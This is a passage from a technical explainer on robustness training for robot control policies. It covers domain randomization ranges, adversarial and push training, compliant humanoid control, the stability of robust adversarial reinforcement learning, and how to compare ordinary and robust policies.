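*Vision-language-action models* are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Chen and colleagues tested one of these, π0.5, on a simulated task in which a two-armed robot inserts a battery into a computer mouse. They had fine-tuned the model on demonstrations, without robustness training. At the strongest settings, it kept 95% of its undisturbed performance under altered gravity but only 33% under blur. A brightness change that altered the picture about seven times as much as the blur barely reduced performance.

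This pattern resembles that of the ordinary Atari agents, which tolerated moderate brightness changes but collapsed under blur. If adversarial training affected π0.5 as it did SA-DDQN, π0.5 would handle blur better and brightness changes worse. Nobody appears to have tested this. The score measures how closely the arms follow a recorded demonstration, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the robot failed the task.

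Two papers called *RobustVLA* test ways of making such models more robust. In one, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) continued training a model by reinforcement learning in simulated manipulation tasks, penalizing sharp reactions to small changes in the image and large changes in behaviour between updates. The model succeeded 82.5% of the time across five kinds of altered image, compared with 80.8% for RIPT-VLA, a reinforcement-learning method without these penalties. With random errors added to the commands, it succeeded 54.8% of the time, compared with 50.5% for RIPT-VLA.

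The averages again hide some losses. When the researchers combined a rotated image with noisy commands, their method succeeded in 68.2% of attempts on one group of tasks, compared with 72.2% for RIPT-VLA. A version that raised the noise gradually during training reached 82.0% on the same tasks, but only 79.2% on another group, where RIPT-VLA reached 82.2%. These gaps are small, and RIPT-VLA was hardly reliable on either group, so they aren't introduced failures. The main tests use the same kinds of disturbance as the training, so they measure how well the method protects against those disturbances, not whether the protection carries over to others.

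The other paper, *RobustVLA* (2025), does test disturbances outside a method's target. It examines BYOVLA, which replaces distracting parts of the camera image while the robot is working, without changing the policy's training. BYOVLA improved performance by 22.3% when the image had dead pixels and by 7.3% under random pixel noise, but by only 4.0% on average over all the visual disturbances. It gave no improvement for disturbances that didn't involve the image, because cleaning up a picture can't correct a motor that carries out the wrong command. In the hopping robot, protection spread from readings to commands. Whether that happens depends on how a method works, since a method that only repairs the input can't protect against disturbed commands.

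## When does randomizing the simulator make a robot behave worse?

Domain randomization improved average scores in the *RobustRLlib* benchmark, but whether it helps a particular robot depends largely on the ranges from which the simulator draws. A range can be so wide that the policy trains on conditions the robot will never meet, or it can miss the true value. Sometimes the simulator has no setting for the effect that causes problems on the real robot, so no range can include it. The fix depends on the fault, because an engineer has to narrow a range that is too wide but often has to widen one that misses the true value.

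### From a list of parameters to a walking robot

TOCABI is a humanoid robot that is 180 cm tall and weighs about 100 kg. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* describes its training, which is typical of the procedure.

Engineers start by choosing which properties to vary. For TOCABI, these were floor friction, the mass and centre of mass of the body parts, the damping and inertia of the joints, the torque the motors produce for a given current, the delay before a command takes effect, sensor errors, and pushes. Engineers then set a range for each property around their best estimate, which usually comes from measurements or the manufacturer's data. For instance, TOCABI's body parts could have between 0.6 and 1.4 times their normal mass.

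The simulator then draws from these ranges, so one simulated robot may be 20% too heavy and respond 7 milliseconds late, while another is light and stands on a slippery floor. TOCABI's training ran 4,096 such robots in parallel, with attempts of up to 20 seconds. The policy chose 125 actions a second and about 983 million in total, or 91 days of simulated experience.

Finally, the engineers copy the policy to the robot without giving the policy the robot's actual values for the randomized parameters. TOCABI's policy has a memory, so it can in principle infer some of these values from how the body responds.

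### How wide is too wide?

The researchers compared three sets of ranges for TOCABI. They measured how well the robot kept to the commanded forward speed using the root-mean-square error:

$$\mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(v_t-v_t^{\mathrm{cmd}}\right)^2}$$

Here $v_t$ is the robot's forward speed at step $t$, $v_t^{\mathrm{cmd}}$ is the commanded speed, and $T$ is the number of steps.

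| Ranges | Friction and mass (times normal) | Motor torque | Delay | Forward-speed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.8 to 1.2 | ±10% | 0 to 5 ms | 0.345 m/s |
| Reference | 0.6 to 1.4 | ±20% | 0 to 10 ms | 0.201 m/s |
| Wide | 0.4 to 1.6 | ±30% | 0 to 15 ms | 0.265 m/s |

Error was highest with the narrowest ranges, 71% above the error with the reference ranges. With the wide ranges, it was 32% above. The comparison is stronger evidence against randomizing too little than against randomizing too much, although the researchers cite it as evidence that excessive randomization makes a policy conservative.

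The description of the range comparison omits the test conditions, but the reference error of 0.2013 m/s matches, to all four decimal places, a result from another test in the same work. That test ran in simulation under nominal conditions with a maximum forward command of 0.8 m/s. The range comparison almost certainly used the same test, so it doesn't show how the three policies would walk on the physical robot.

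Even under these nominal conditions, the policies faced unfamiliar physics, because they had trained in one simulator, Isaac Gym, and were tested in another, MuJoCo. Two simulators can calculate the contact between a foot and the floor differently even when all their listed parameters match. A policy trained on narrow ranges may have done poorly because it relied too heavily on details of Isaac Gym.

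The wide ranges may have done worse than the reference ranges because they gave the policy little practice near nominal conditions. The wide ranges for friction, mass, joint inertia, motor torque and delay are each three times as wide as the narrow ones. If the simulator draws the five values independently and uniformly, the chance that all of them fall inside the narrow ranges is $(1/3)^5$, or 1 in 243. Of 4,096 simulated robots, about 17 would be in that region at any time. The policy also learns from neighbouring conditions, but nominal conditions have little influence on training.

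The researchers do not give the number of training runs in this comparison, and they changed all the ranges together, so we cannot tell which one mattered. They had also adjusted the reference ranges to balance robustness against nominal accuracy, which makes it less surprising that those ranges came out best. Sideways and turning accuracy hardly changed with range width. If wide ranges had made the policy cautious in general, we might expect both to get worse.

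### Slow, inaccurate or on the floor

A policy can follow commands less accurately without failing. The tests on TOCABI measured speed, accuracy and success separately, and the results differed across these measures.

In a simulated test with a commanded speed of 0.8 m/s, the policies trained with the reference ranges averaged 0.42 m/s under nominal conditions. With joint damping and friction at the top of their randomized ranges, still inside the disturbance set, the average dropped to 0.17 m/s, about a fifth of the commanded speed.

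This result is hard to reconcile with the range comparison. A robot that averages 0.42 m/s under a constant command of 0.8 m/s has a root-mean-square error of at least 0.38 m/s, but the reported error is 0.201 m/s. The two tests must have differed, perhaps because one raised the commanded speed gradually. The discrepancy is larger than any difference between the three sets of ranges, so their ranking is tentative.

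A third simulated test measured how often the robot completed a 20-second walk at 0.4 m/s. The researchers drew conditions from the training ranges and kept the sensor errors and pushes switched on. Of 2,048 simulated robots, 120 failed (5.9%). When the ranges were 10% wider than in training, 216 failed (10.5%). These robots failed the task rather than just walking slowly, but the test didn't include an ordinarily trained policy for comparison, so we can't tell whether randomization caused any of the failures. The study also reports no measurements of energy use, even though training penalized it, so we don't know whether a careful gait uses more or less energy than a brisk one.

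Domain randomization isn't necessarily the reason a robot walks stiffly. In *HuMBLE*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained two policies for the Atlas R1, a humanoid made by Boston Dynamics. One learned partly from about three hours of recorded human movement, and the other used no human recordings. Both had the same observations, actions and domain randomization. On the physical robot, the policy trained on human movement swung its arms, straightened its knees and rolled its feet from heel to toe. The other policy coordinated its upper and lower body less well. Since the randomization was the same, it can't explain the difference.

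Response speed also needs careful interpretation. In simulation, the policy trained on human movement usually took longer to reach high speeds than the other policy. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how gradually people accelerate. An engineer who compared only the response times might have blamed the delay on too much randomization.

Randomization didn't prevent the Atlas R1 from walking fast either. At a commanded forward speed of 2 m/s, its steady speed was off by 0.20 m/s on hardware and 0.13 m/s in simulation. At 1.2 m/s, the errors were 0.06 and 0.03 m/s. The largest errors came from turning on the spot at 3 rad/s, where the turning rate was off by up to 0.60 rad/s on hardware and 0.53 rad/s in simulation, so most of this error already existed in simulation. Without a policy trained on fixed physics for comparison, the results can't show whether randomization slowed the Atlas,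 but they do show that randomization doesn't always make a policy overly cautious.

These tests took place on flat ground. Zhang and colleagues expect that more extensive randomization would let the robot handle mildly rough ground.

### A range in the wrong place

Danesh and colleagues describe failures in a four-legged robot, the ANYmal-D. They link an overestimated payload to over-lifting and tip-overs, an underestimated one to crouching, and overestimated friction to slipping.

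The payload cases have a plausible mechanical explanation, although the researchers did not test one. The motors behave somewhat like springs that pull the joints towards the policy's target positions. Under a load, the body sags below the target height, so the policy learns to aim higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the legs together have a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre. A policy that expects an extra 10 kg aims about 2 cm higher, so without the load the body ends up about 2 cm too high. If the policy expects too little weight, the body ends up too low. The policy can observe the joint angles, so it may correct part of the error.

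A foot can push sideways on the floor with a force of at most the friction coefficient times the weight on the foot. A policy trained only on friction coefficients of 1.5 or more can rely on a sideways push of 1.5 times that weight. If the real coefficient is 0.5, the floor supplies only a third of that force and the foot slides.

These explanations make the three cases believable, but Danesh and colleagues only illustrate them with pictures. They measured the return in simulation and the disagreement between several networks that estimate the value of an action. They used this disagreement as a warning sign. For a policy trained with payloads between −1 and 1 kg, the networks disagreed too much on data recorded from the physical robot, so the researchers did not deploy the policy. After they widened the range to ±3 kg and trained the policy further, the disagreement was acceptable.

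The policy with the wider payload range then walked on concrete, carpet and smooth terrazzo in 60-second trials, some with a 3 kg payload, which was at the edge of its training range. It completed every trial without falling or overloading a motor. The researchers report no hardware trials of the ±1 kg policy or of one trained with the simulator's default range of ±5 kg, so it is unclear whether the first would have failed or the second would have walked too cautiously. A policy trained on the original friction range of 1.5 to 2.0 would have been suitable for testing the slipping case, but the researchers widened that range too before deployment.

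Simulated payload also doesn't seem to affect posture the same way in every case. Danesh and colleagues associate heavy simulated loads with a body carried too high. But the TRON 1 policy described earlier crouched after training with loads of up to 20 kg, and another team observed that a four-legged robot trained with randomization carried its body lower. The reward, the motors and the other randomized properties probably all affect the posture the policy learns, so an engineer who sees a robot crouching can't conclude that the simulated payload was too light.

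A misplaced range is also easy to mistake for one that is too wide, since both can degrade nominal performance. In the motor-strength example, training for strengths from 2 to 4 gives a worst-case gain of 1/3, which is too low for the nominal motor to reach the target in time. Widening the range to 0.5 to 4.5 raises the gain to 0.4, which is high enough for the nominal motor to succeed.

### A cable that starts in the wrong position

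The strongest hardware evidence for wider randomization in this group of studies comes from *SILO* (Tao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a policy in simulation to pull a cable through a U-shaped clip with a robot arm. The policy observes four points on the cable near the gripper, the gripper's position, and the arm's joint angles.

The researchers varied where the cable could lie at the start of training attempts, which changed the angle at which it entered the clip. This randomizes the starting position rather than the simulator's physics, but it raises the same question about the width of the range. They then tested each policy on the physical arm from the same 20 starting arrangements, with entry angles between −60 and 60 degrees.

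| Range of starting positions in training | Successes on the physical arm |
|---|---|
| None | 5 of 20 |
| 0.10 m | 5 of 20 |
| 0.20 m | 8 of 20 |
| 0.40 m | 15 of 20 |

If the range made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the first and last rows would arise by chance only about once in 500 comparisons. The gap between 8 and 15 successes is less certain. Each row comes from only one trained policy.

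Tao and colleagues link two kinds of failure to insufficient randomization. In one, the cable snags on the clip and the arm doesn't make the small corrections needed to free it. In the other, the arm misses the clip. Even the policy trained with the widest range sometimes snagged the cable, but it failed only at the most extreme entry angles.

Widening the range probably didn't introduce any failures, because the policy trained on the widest range succeeded at all the moderate angles. A policy with no randomization could have done better only at the extreme angles, where it had the least relevant training. But the experiment doesn't show how wide a range can usefully be, because the widest range tested was also the best. The test also covered a broad set of angles, and a narrower range might work just as well in a factory that always presents the cable at the same angle.

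Even the policy trained with no randomization sometimes succeeded on unfamiliar starting positions. Tao and colleagues suggest that exploration helped. During training, reinforcement learning adds randomness to the policy's actions to discover better ones. This moves the cable into positions the engineers never specified, so even training with fixed starting positions includes some variation.

### Walking without randomized physics

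Some robots don't need randomized physics in training. Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, trained policies for the Laikago, a four-legged robot, in a simulator with fixed physics. Without further training or adaptation, the physical robot could trot (moving diagonally opposite legs together) and pace (moving both legs on one side together).

The researchers then measured how much disturbance each policy could withstand. A test counted as a success if the robot kept its balance for more than 10 seconds, even if it ignored the commanded speed. The simulated figures are averages over three trained policies per gait, while the hardware figures come from one policy per gait. The motor gain is the stiffness with which a motor pulls its joint towards the target position, normally 40 Nm/rad. A lower figure in the motor gain column means the policy tolerated a weaker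 pull.

| Gait and setting | Added mass | Lowest motor gain | Delay | Uphill slope | Downhill slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trot, simulation | 9 kg | 27 | 17 ms | 11° | 6° |
| Trot, physical robot | 10 kg | 27 | 16 ms | 4° | 6° |
| Pace, simulation | 20 kg | 23 | 17 ms | 13° | 11° |
| Pace, physical robot | 8 kg | 30 | 16 ms | 4° | 6° |

Simulation considerably overstated some of these limits. The pacing robot carried 20 kg in simulation but only 8 kg in reality, and with both gaits the robot could climb only much gentler slopes on hardware. But the margins were still large compared with the likely errors in the simulator. According to Xie and colleagues, the manufacturer's figure for the body's mass is usually accurate to within 5%, and the actual delay is typically below 4 milliseconds.

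Earlier researchers had used the same type of robot and similar gaits, but their policies did not transfer directly to hardware. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to two design choices. Their policy received an estimate of the body's velocity, which the earlier policies did not, and their motors had a gain of 40 instead of 220. When a joint is 0.1 radians from its target, the corrective torque is 4 newton-metres at a gain of 40 and 22 newton-metres at a gain of 220. A small error in the predicted moment of contact can therefore produce a much larger jolt in a robot with higher-gain motors.

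Xie and colleagues conclude that randomization alone can't compensate for these choices. They also report that unnecessary randomization can make a policy conservative while adding little robustness. They recommend testing a policy in a second simulator first, then randomizing only the properties that cause trouble there. This is sensible advice for a robot like the Laikago. Its policies already tolerated mass errors well beyond the 20% that engineers typically randomize, so randomizing mass could add little.

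Other robots may still need randomization despite this result. The bicycle robot and the robot hand described earlier both failed without it. A trotting robot always has two feet to help it recover, whereas a bicycle has to keep steering to stay balanced. Xie and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for faster movements such as galloping and jumping.

### When no range contains the problem

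Randomization can vary only the properties that the simulator includes. The TOCABI study expresses this limit as an equation:

$$\bar M(q)\ddot q+\bar C(q,\dot q)+\bar G(q)+\bar\tau_{\mathrm{contact}}(s)=\tau_{\mathrm{input}}+\tau_{\mathrm{DR}}(s;p)$$

Here $q$, $\dot q$ and $\ddot q$ are the joint positions, speeds and accelerations. The terms on the left describe the nominal robot's inertia, the forces that arise from its motion, gravity, and contact with the ground in state $s$. On the right, $\tau_{\mathrm{input}}$ is the torque from the motors, and $\tau_{\mathrm{DR}}(s;p)$ contains everything that changes when the simulator draws a set of parameters $p$.

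Randomizing the parameters is equivalent to adding torques to the nominal robot, but the parameters can produce only certain torques. Extra damping produces a torque that opposes motion and disappears when the joint stops. A heavier leg increases the torque from gravity. If a torque acts on the real robot that no combination of parameters can produce, widening the ranges won't reproduce it.

The researchers tested this in simulation by attaching a spring to every joint that pulled it back towards its starting position with a stiffness of 250 newton-metres per radian. A joint 0.2 radians from that position was under 50 newton-metres of torque, even when it wasn't moving. None of the randomized properties has this effect.

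Of three policies trained with domain randomization, two made the robot collapse and the third made no forward progress. Policies trained with artificial torques in place of most of the randomization ranges averaged 0.36 m/s, so walking with the springs was possible. But the experiment doesn't show that randomization made the robot worse, because it didn't include an ordinarily trained policy for comparison.

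A hardware test had a similar result. The researchers gave TOCABI different feet, which added 3 kg to each leg, mounted extra batteries on its body, and had it walk across a gym mat 6 cm thick. The robot fell with every policy trained by domain randomization, although it had walked successfully on the laboratory floor with such policies. The training ranges didn't cover the soft mat, but extra mass is easy to randomize. Because the test combined all of these changes, it can't show how much the mat contributed to the falls.

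The cable-routing arm's simulated motors did not respond exactly like the real ones. Even after careful tuning, the joints were off by an average of 0.5 degrees. When the researchers sent the policy's actions directly to the arm, it failed in all 20 attempts. After they added a penalty for collisions during training, without changing the randomization ranges, it succeeded in 10.

Tao and colleagues got better results by running the simulator alongside the real arm. At each step, the system applied the policy's action to a simulated arm, then told the real arm to move to the resulting joint positions. The real arm no longer had to respond to the original action as the simulated one did. It succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts, without a collision penalty. Randomizing the motor response might also have helped, but the researchers did not test that. With randomization, the policy would have had to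 cope with many possible responses, whereas running the simulator alongside the arm let the policy keep relying on the response it had learned.

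## What goes wrong when robots are trained to resist pushes?

During push training, the simulator shoves the robot at unpredictable moments, and the robot loses reward if it falls or strays from its task. This usually makes the robot harder to knock over, but it can also make it push back against a person or object it should give way to. If a second policy learns to choose the pushes, training can become unstable.

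### Random pushes and learned pushes

In *FACET*, Xu, Weng and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with random pushes on a simulated Go2, a four-legged robot of about 15 kg. Each push lasted 0.4 to 0.6 seconds and peaked at 80 to 200 newtons, so the strongest exceeded the robot's weight of about 147 newtons. They then pushed the robot sideways as it walked at 1.5 m/s. A policy trained without pushes soon failed as the force grew, while the push-trained policy withstood medium pushes but not the largest ones.

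Many random pushes arrive when the robot can easily cope with them. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL; Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) instead trains an adversary to find the pushes that do the most damage.

1. Two policies start with random weights. One controls the robot, and the other applies forces at chosen points, such as the foot of a hopping robot.
2. The algorithm holds the adversary fixed, runs the simulation, and updates the robot's policy to increase its return.
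3. It then holds the robot's policy fixed and updates the adversary. The adversary's reward at each step is the robot's reward with the sign reversed.
4. The two phases alternate, for 500 rounds in most of the tasks.

This is the worst-case objective again, where the disturbances are all forces up to a limit $F_{\max}$. If $F_{\max}$ is zero, the method is just ordinary training, but if it is very large, the adversary can stop the robot from ever doing its task, so the robot has no successes to learn from. Pinto and colleagues warn that excessive forces bias the experience the robot collects and make learning unstable.

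Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning found almost no loss in undisturbed performance when training used forces the researchers considered reasonable. They trained 50 policies per task and compared the best from each method without any disturbance. The paper's method, RARL, scored higher than the baseline on a running robot (5,444 against 5,093) and a two-legged walker (5,854 against 5,418), and slightly lower on a swimming robot (354 against 358) and a hopping one (3,590 against 3,614). Both scored 1,000 on balancing a pole. RARL also coped better with changes in body mass and floor friction, although its training varied neither. All the tests were in simulation.

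The adversary sometimes applied forces that few robots will encounter. When the hopping robot's foot touched the ground, for example, the adversary pulled it upwards to reduce its grip. Pinto and colleagues would reply that the force stands in for an error in the simulator, since lifting the foot reduces grip much as a slippery floor does. Their friction results support this, but don't show whether training against such forces helps a physical robot.

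### Stiffness protects the pose but not the person

Suppose a robot's outstretched hand behaves like a spring. Its stiffness $K$ is the force needed to move it by one metre, so a force $F$ moves it by $x=F/K$.

| Stiffness | Force when something moves the hand 5 cm | Distance a 50 N push moves the hand |
|---|---|---|
| 100 N/m | 5 N | 50 cm |
| 1,000 N/m | 50 N | 5 cm |

The stiffer hand is better for carrying a tray through a crowd because a 50-newton bump moves it only 5 cm. But if a person is standing 5 cm inside the hand's path, the stiffer hand presses on them with 50 newtons, while the softer hand would press with 5.

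A typical reward penalizes movement away from the intended pose but not the force on the person. If the penalty is the squared distance from that pose, a push of force $F$ against a hand of stiffness $K$ lowers the reward by $(F/K)^2$. Raising the stiffness from 100 to 1,000 N/m cuts this penalty to a hundredth. Without pushes, $F$ is zero and the stiffness of this idealized hand makes no difference. Push training with this reward should therefore favour the stiffest response that the motors and the robot's balance allow. A real robot has errors to correct even without pushes, so ordinary training can also make it fairly stiff.

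Engineers who train a robot to imitate recorded human movement often end an attempt once the robot strays too far from the recording. This rule also discourages yielding, because a robot that yields to a strong push loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards. In *SoftMimic*, Margolis, Wang and colleagues (2025) had to relax the rule before a policy could learn to yield from rewards alone.

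### How hard do the robots push back?

The most direct hardware comparison comes from *GentleHumanoid*, in which Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained three policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot to follow human movements. They trained one without external forces, one with forces of up to 30 newtons on the hands, and one to limit its own force. They then pulled on the physical robot's wrist with a hand-held force gauge. Moving the arm took 51.14 newtons with the push-trained policy and 24.59 newtons with the policy trained without pushes. The force-limiting policy, with its limit set to 10 newtons, yielded at about that force.

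The doubling fits the spring argument, but a simulated test by the same researchers gave the opposite order. The robot held a hugging pose while a force pulled against it. Its hand resisted with more than 20 newtons under the policy trained without pushes, a little over 13 under the push-trained policy, and about 10 under the force-limited one. Lu and colleagues don't explain the reversal. The hardware figures for the first two policies are single peak readings, so they may depend partly on how the person pulled. Together, the two tests leave it uncertain whether push training generally makes a robot stiffer.

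Margolis and colleagues measured stiffness directly, also with a G1 but in simulation. They trained their baseline policy under the same external forces as their compliant policy, but rewarded it only for following the original motion. Under the baseline policy, the robot's hands had a stiffness of about 550 N/m, so moving one by 5 cm would take about 27 newtons. This figure probably understates how rigidly the robot held its arms, because it tended to shuffle its feet when pushed, which the test counted as yielding.

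| Measurement | Tracking reward, no pushes | Tracking reward, with pushes | Trained to yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force to move the wrist, physical G1 (Lu and colleagues) | 24.59 N | 51.14 N | about 10 N |
| Hand force in a hug, simulated G1 (Lu and colleagues) | over 20 N | over 13 N | about 10 N |
| Hand stiffness, simulated G1 (Margolis and colleagues) | not measured | about 550 N/m | adjustable, 40 to 1,000 N/m |

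Even the force on the physical robot's wrist isn't clearly a failure introduced by push training, because that depends on how much force the task allows. If the limit were 30 newtons, the policy trained without pushes would pass and the push-trained one would fail, but a hug probably calls for a lower limit. Lu and colleagues take 16 cm² as a realistic contact area, so the push-trained policy's 51 newtons would be a pressure of about 32 kilopascals and the other policy's 25 newtons about 15. They cite research that recommends less than 13 kilopascals for comfort, so both policies would press too hard. Both also failed when the robot had to hold a balloon, squeezing until the robot lost its balance and dropped the balloon.

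### The pushes, the reward or the motors?

How stiffly a joint resists a push depends on both its motor gain and the policy, which can move the joint's target many times a second. At the Laikago's gain of 40, a joint pushed 0.1 radians off target resists with 4 newton-metres, and a higher gain would make it resist harder. If the policy shifts the target 0.4 radians against the push, the joint resists with 20 newton-metres, as if the gain were 200. If the policy instead shifts the target 0.08 radians with the push, the resistance falls to 0.8 newton-metres.

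Margolis and colleagues confirmed this with a compliant policy that took the desired stiffness as an input and covered a 25-fold range without changing the motor gains. The gains did not determine the stiffness here, though they can still affect how easily a policy learns and how well it transfers to hardware.

The reward is a more likely cause of the stiffness than the pushes. The stiff baseline and the compliant policy trained against the same distribution of forces, so the forces can't explain the difference between them. The two policies earned reward for different behaviour, and Margolis and colleagues also changed the starting poses and the rule for ending attempts to suit that behaviour. The same pattern appeared in the FACET experiment, which used a four-legged robot. Its push-trained baseline earned reward for keeping to a commanded speed, and it resisted strong pushes stiffly until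 it fell. Xu and colleagues trained their own policy with the same pushes but rewarded it for moving like a mass on a spring, and it survived larger pushes by stepping along with them.

Another test measured the simulated robot's change in momentum over the half-second after it walked into a wall at 1.5 m/s. The policy that imitated a spring reduced this change by 80%, apparently relative to the push-trained baseline. This shows how much a different reward can help, but the reported test doesn't include the policy trained without pushes, so it can't show that push training made collisions worse.

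The tracking reward is therefore the best-supported cause of the stiffness. Pushes encourage stiffness under that reward, but a robot also needs them to learn to yield under a different one. Removing them from training would leave a robot that falls more easily and may still be too stiff to touch safely.

### Teaching a humanoid to yield

SoftMimic changes the pose that earns the reward. If the recorded motion puts the hand at $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and an external force $F$ acts on it, the rewarded position becomes

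$$p_{\mathrm{des}}=p_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac{F}{K}$$

where $K$ is the stiffness the operator has asked for. Moving only the hand could topple the robot, so software first calculates a whole-body pose that yields by the right amount while keeping the feet in place. The policy sees the original motion but earns reward for matching the yielding one. It has no force sensor and has to infer the push from its joints' recent movements.

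Errors in estimating force and position limit how soft or stiff the robot can usefully be. The force estimate was off by about 4 newtons on average, which at a stiffness of 40 N/m displaces the hand by 10 cm, the most the researchers would accept. At 1,000 N/m, an error of 1 cm in the estimated position produces a force error of 10 newtons, which was also their limit. They trained only at stiffnesses between 40 and 1,000 N/m.

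In simulated collisions with a wall, a table and a misplaced box, the compliant policy applied roughly half as much force as the stiff baseline. However, it was less accurate when nothing touched the robot. The average joint error rose from 2.0 to 5.0 degrees while picking up a box, but only from 6.1 to 6.4 while walking. Without the calculated poses, the policy followed the requested stiffness less well, especially when the operator wanted the robot to be soft. Margolis and colleagues describe a purely stiff policy as a strong *local optimum*, meaning that small changes to it lower the reward even though a very different policy would do better.

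GentleHumanoid extends yielding from the hands to the elbows and shoulders, which also touch a person during a hug. In its training model, a virtual spring pulls each of these points towards the intended motion with a force capped at a limit between 5 and 15 newtons. Without the cap, the force would keep growing as someone moved the arm further from its target. On the physical robot, the contact force sometimes exceeded the limit by 1 to 3 newtons. *ILA* (2026) continues this work with a transferable adapter for compliant humanoid motion tracking.

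Training a robot for compliance doesn't have to make it weak. On a physical Go2, Xu and colleagues set the virtual spring's stiffness to zero, and the robot followed a gentle pull on a string. With the stiffness set high, it pulled a 10 kg payload over a pulley. The push-trained baseline failed beyond 5 kg, often collapsing or spinning on the spot, and the manufacturer's controller pulled only 2.5 kg. But someone still has to choose the stiffness. Margolis and colleagues expect robots to need high stiffness for lifting a heavy box and low stiffness for handing an object to a person, and they leave the choice to future work.

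### When the adversary breaks the training

Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), examined RARL's alternating updates in linear-quadratic control, where they could calculate each update exactly. Their main example has a single state $x$, a controller's command $u$ and an adversary's disturbance $\delta$:

$$x_{t+1}=2.7x_t-0.45u_t-0.15\delta_t$$

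Without control, $x$ grows 2.7-fold at every step. The controller sets $u_t=-kx_t$ and the adversary sets $\delta_t=-\ell x_t$, which gives

$$x_{t+1}=(2.7+0.45k+0.15\ell)\,x_t$$

The system is stable if the multiplier in brackets lies between −1 and 1. At each step the controller receives a penalty of $x_t^2+u_t^2-2.07\delta_t^2$, which the adversary tries to make as large as possible. The last term reduces the penalty as the disturbance grows, which discourages the adversary from using large disturbances. It takes the place of RARL's limit on force.

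Suppose training starts with $k=-4.6$. Without an adversary the multiplier is 0.63, so the controller is stable. But a constant disturbance of one unit pushes the state to a distance of $0.15/(1-0.63)=0.41$ from zero. The controller's loss is then $(1+4.6^2)\times0.41^2$, or about 3.6 per step, while the adversary's penalty is only 2.07. Doubling the disturbance quadruples the adversary's net benefit, so the adversary has no best strategy and keeps getting stronger. In the alternating updates, $\ell$ rises past 2.47, the multiplier exceeds 1, and the state grows without limit.

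With $k=-6.6$, even the most damaging disturbance adds only about 1.9 to the controller's cost for every 2.07 of penalty to the adversary, so the adversary has a finite best strategy. Zhang and colleagues call such a controller *robustly stabilizing*, which requires more than stability without an adversary. They prove that this condition is enough for the adversary to have a unique best stable response, and note that it is almost necessary.

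Training can still fail from a good starting point if the controller or the adversary trains for too long before the other responds. Zhang and colleagues started the controller at $k=-6.6$ and gave each side 100 updates at a time. The adversary settled at $\ell=-2.56$. When the controller then trained against this fixed adversary, its updates moved it directly towards instability.

The adversary's penalty is now $2.07\times2.56^2x^2$, or about $13.6x^2$ per step, while the controller's is only $x^2$ for being away from zero, plus $k^2x^2$ for its effort. The controller can gain by letting $x$ stay large so that the adversary keeps incurring its penalty. It therefore weakens its response, and its total penalty falls without limit as $k$ approaches −2.92, where the multiplier reaches 1.

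On the way there, the controller comes to depend on the adversary for stability. At $k=-3.5$, the multiplier is about 0.74 with the adversary present but 1.13 without it, so the controller would keep the system stable during training and lose control in nominal conditions. The best ordinary controller, with $k$ about −5.2, has a multiplier of 0.36 in nominal conditions. In this linear example, adversarial training can introduce a failure that a test would miss if it always included the adversary.

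Zhang and colleagues also prove that training works on a different schedule, in which the adversary trains to its best response after each change to the controller, and the controller then takes one sufficiently small step. If the first controller is robustly stabilizing, every later one is too, and the sequence converges to the controller with the best worst-case performance. The guaranteed error after $N$ controller updates shrinks in proportion to $1/N$.

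Other schedules lack this guarantee. In simulation, single alternating updates and simultaneous updates both worked well from a robustly stabilizing start, but some schedules with several adversary updates per round failed even from that start. The researchers repaired the bad start at $k=-4.6$ by first adjusting the controller until no disturbance could give the adversary a net gain, after which single alternating updates converged. Ordinary training would also have provided a safe start here, because $k=-5.2$ meets the condition, but this may not be true in other systems.

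It is unclear how much of this applies to neural-network policies, because the proofs assume linear dynamics and exact gradients. Globally linear dynamics are rare in practice, according to a review of the work published by NeurIPS (2020). RARL's force limit also rules out a disturbance that grows forever. But the adversary could still knock the robot over in every attempt, and a policy could still learn to exploit one particular adversary. Pinto and colleagues alternated the updates partly to keep the policy from adapting too closely to an adversary that never changes.

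Later work tries to control the adversary in several ways. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) replaces the single adversary with a population, which should make it harder for the robot to rely on one opponent's behavior. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, observe that when a system is hard to stabilize, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. They warn that too strong an adversary can reduce robustness, and they add a constraint intended to keep the system stable during training. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) restrains the adversary and makes training progressively harder, and reports better results than both robust and ordinary baselines on two tasks.

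*Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* studies the convergence of algorithms that learn a policy and an estimate of its value together. It also covers only the linear-quadratic case.

### The humanoid that thrashed on its tether

A 2025 video showed a Unitree H1, a humanoid weighing about 47 kg, flailing violently while hanging from a support. According to VnExpress' *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, the robot's operator, Cix Liv, attributed the behaviour to human error: "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground."

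The explanation is plausible for a policy that balances by pressing its feet against the floor. In the air, moving the legs doesn't produce the usual correction, so the policy may respond to the remaining error with more and larger movements. Nobody has published a test of this on Liv's robot. He also doesn't mention push training or any other robustness training, and a balance policy trained without it might have thrashed the same way.

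## How can an introduced failure be found before deployment?

The video of the thrashing H1 and several of the studies described so far lack a matching run with an ordinarily trained policy. An engineer can make this comparison before deployment by putting ordinary and robust policies through the same trials.

### The comparison, step by step

1. Fix the task before training anything. Write down what counts as success, the disturbance set, and the conditions to test. These should include nominal conditions, points inside the disturbance set, its edges, and points just outside, where the Atari agents appear to have failed.
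2. Train several ordinary and several robust policies, each from a different *seed* (the number that determines a program's random choices). Give both kinds the same network, observations, reward and amount of practice.
3. Train more robust policies at different levels of strictness, for instance with a quarter, half and all of the full disturbance range.
4. Run every policy in matched trials, with the same starting positions and the same disturbances.
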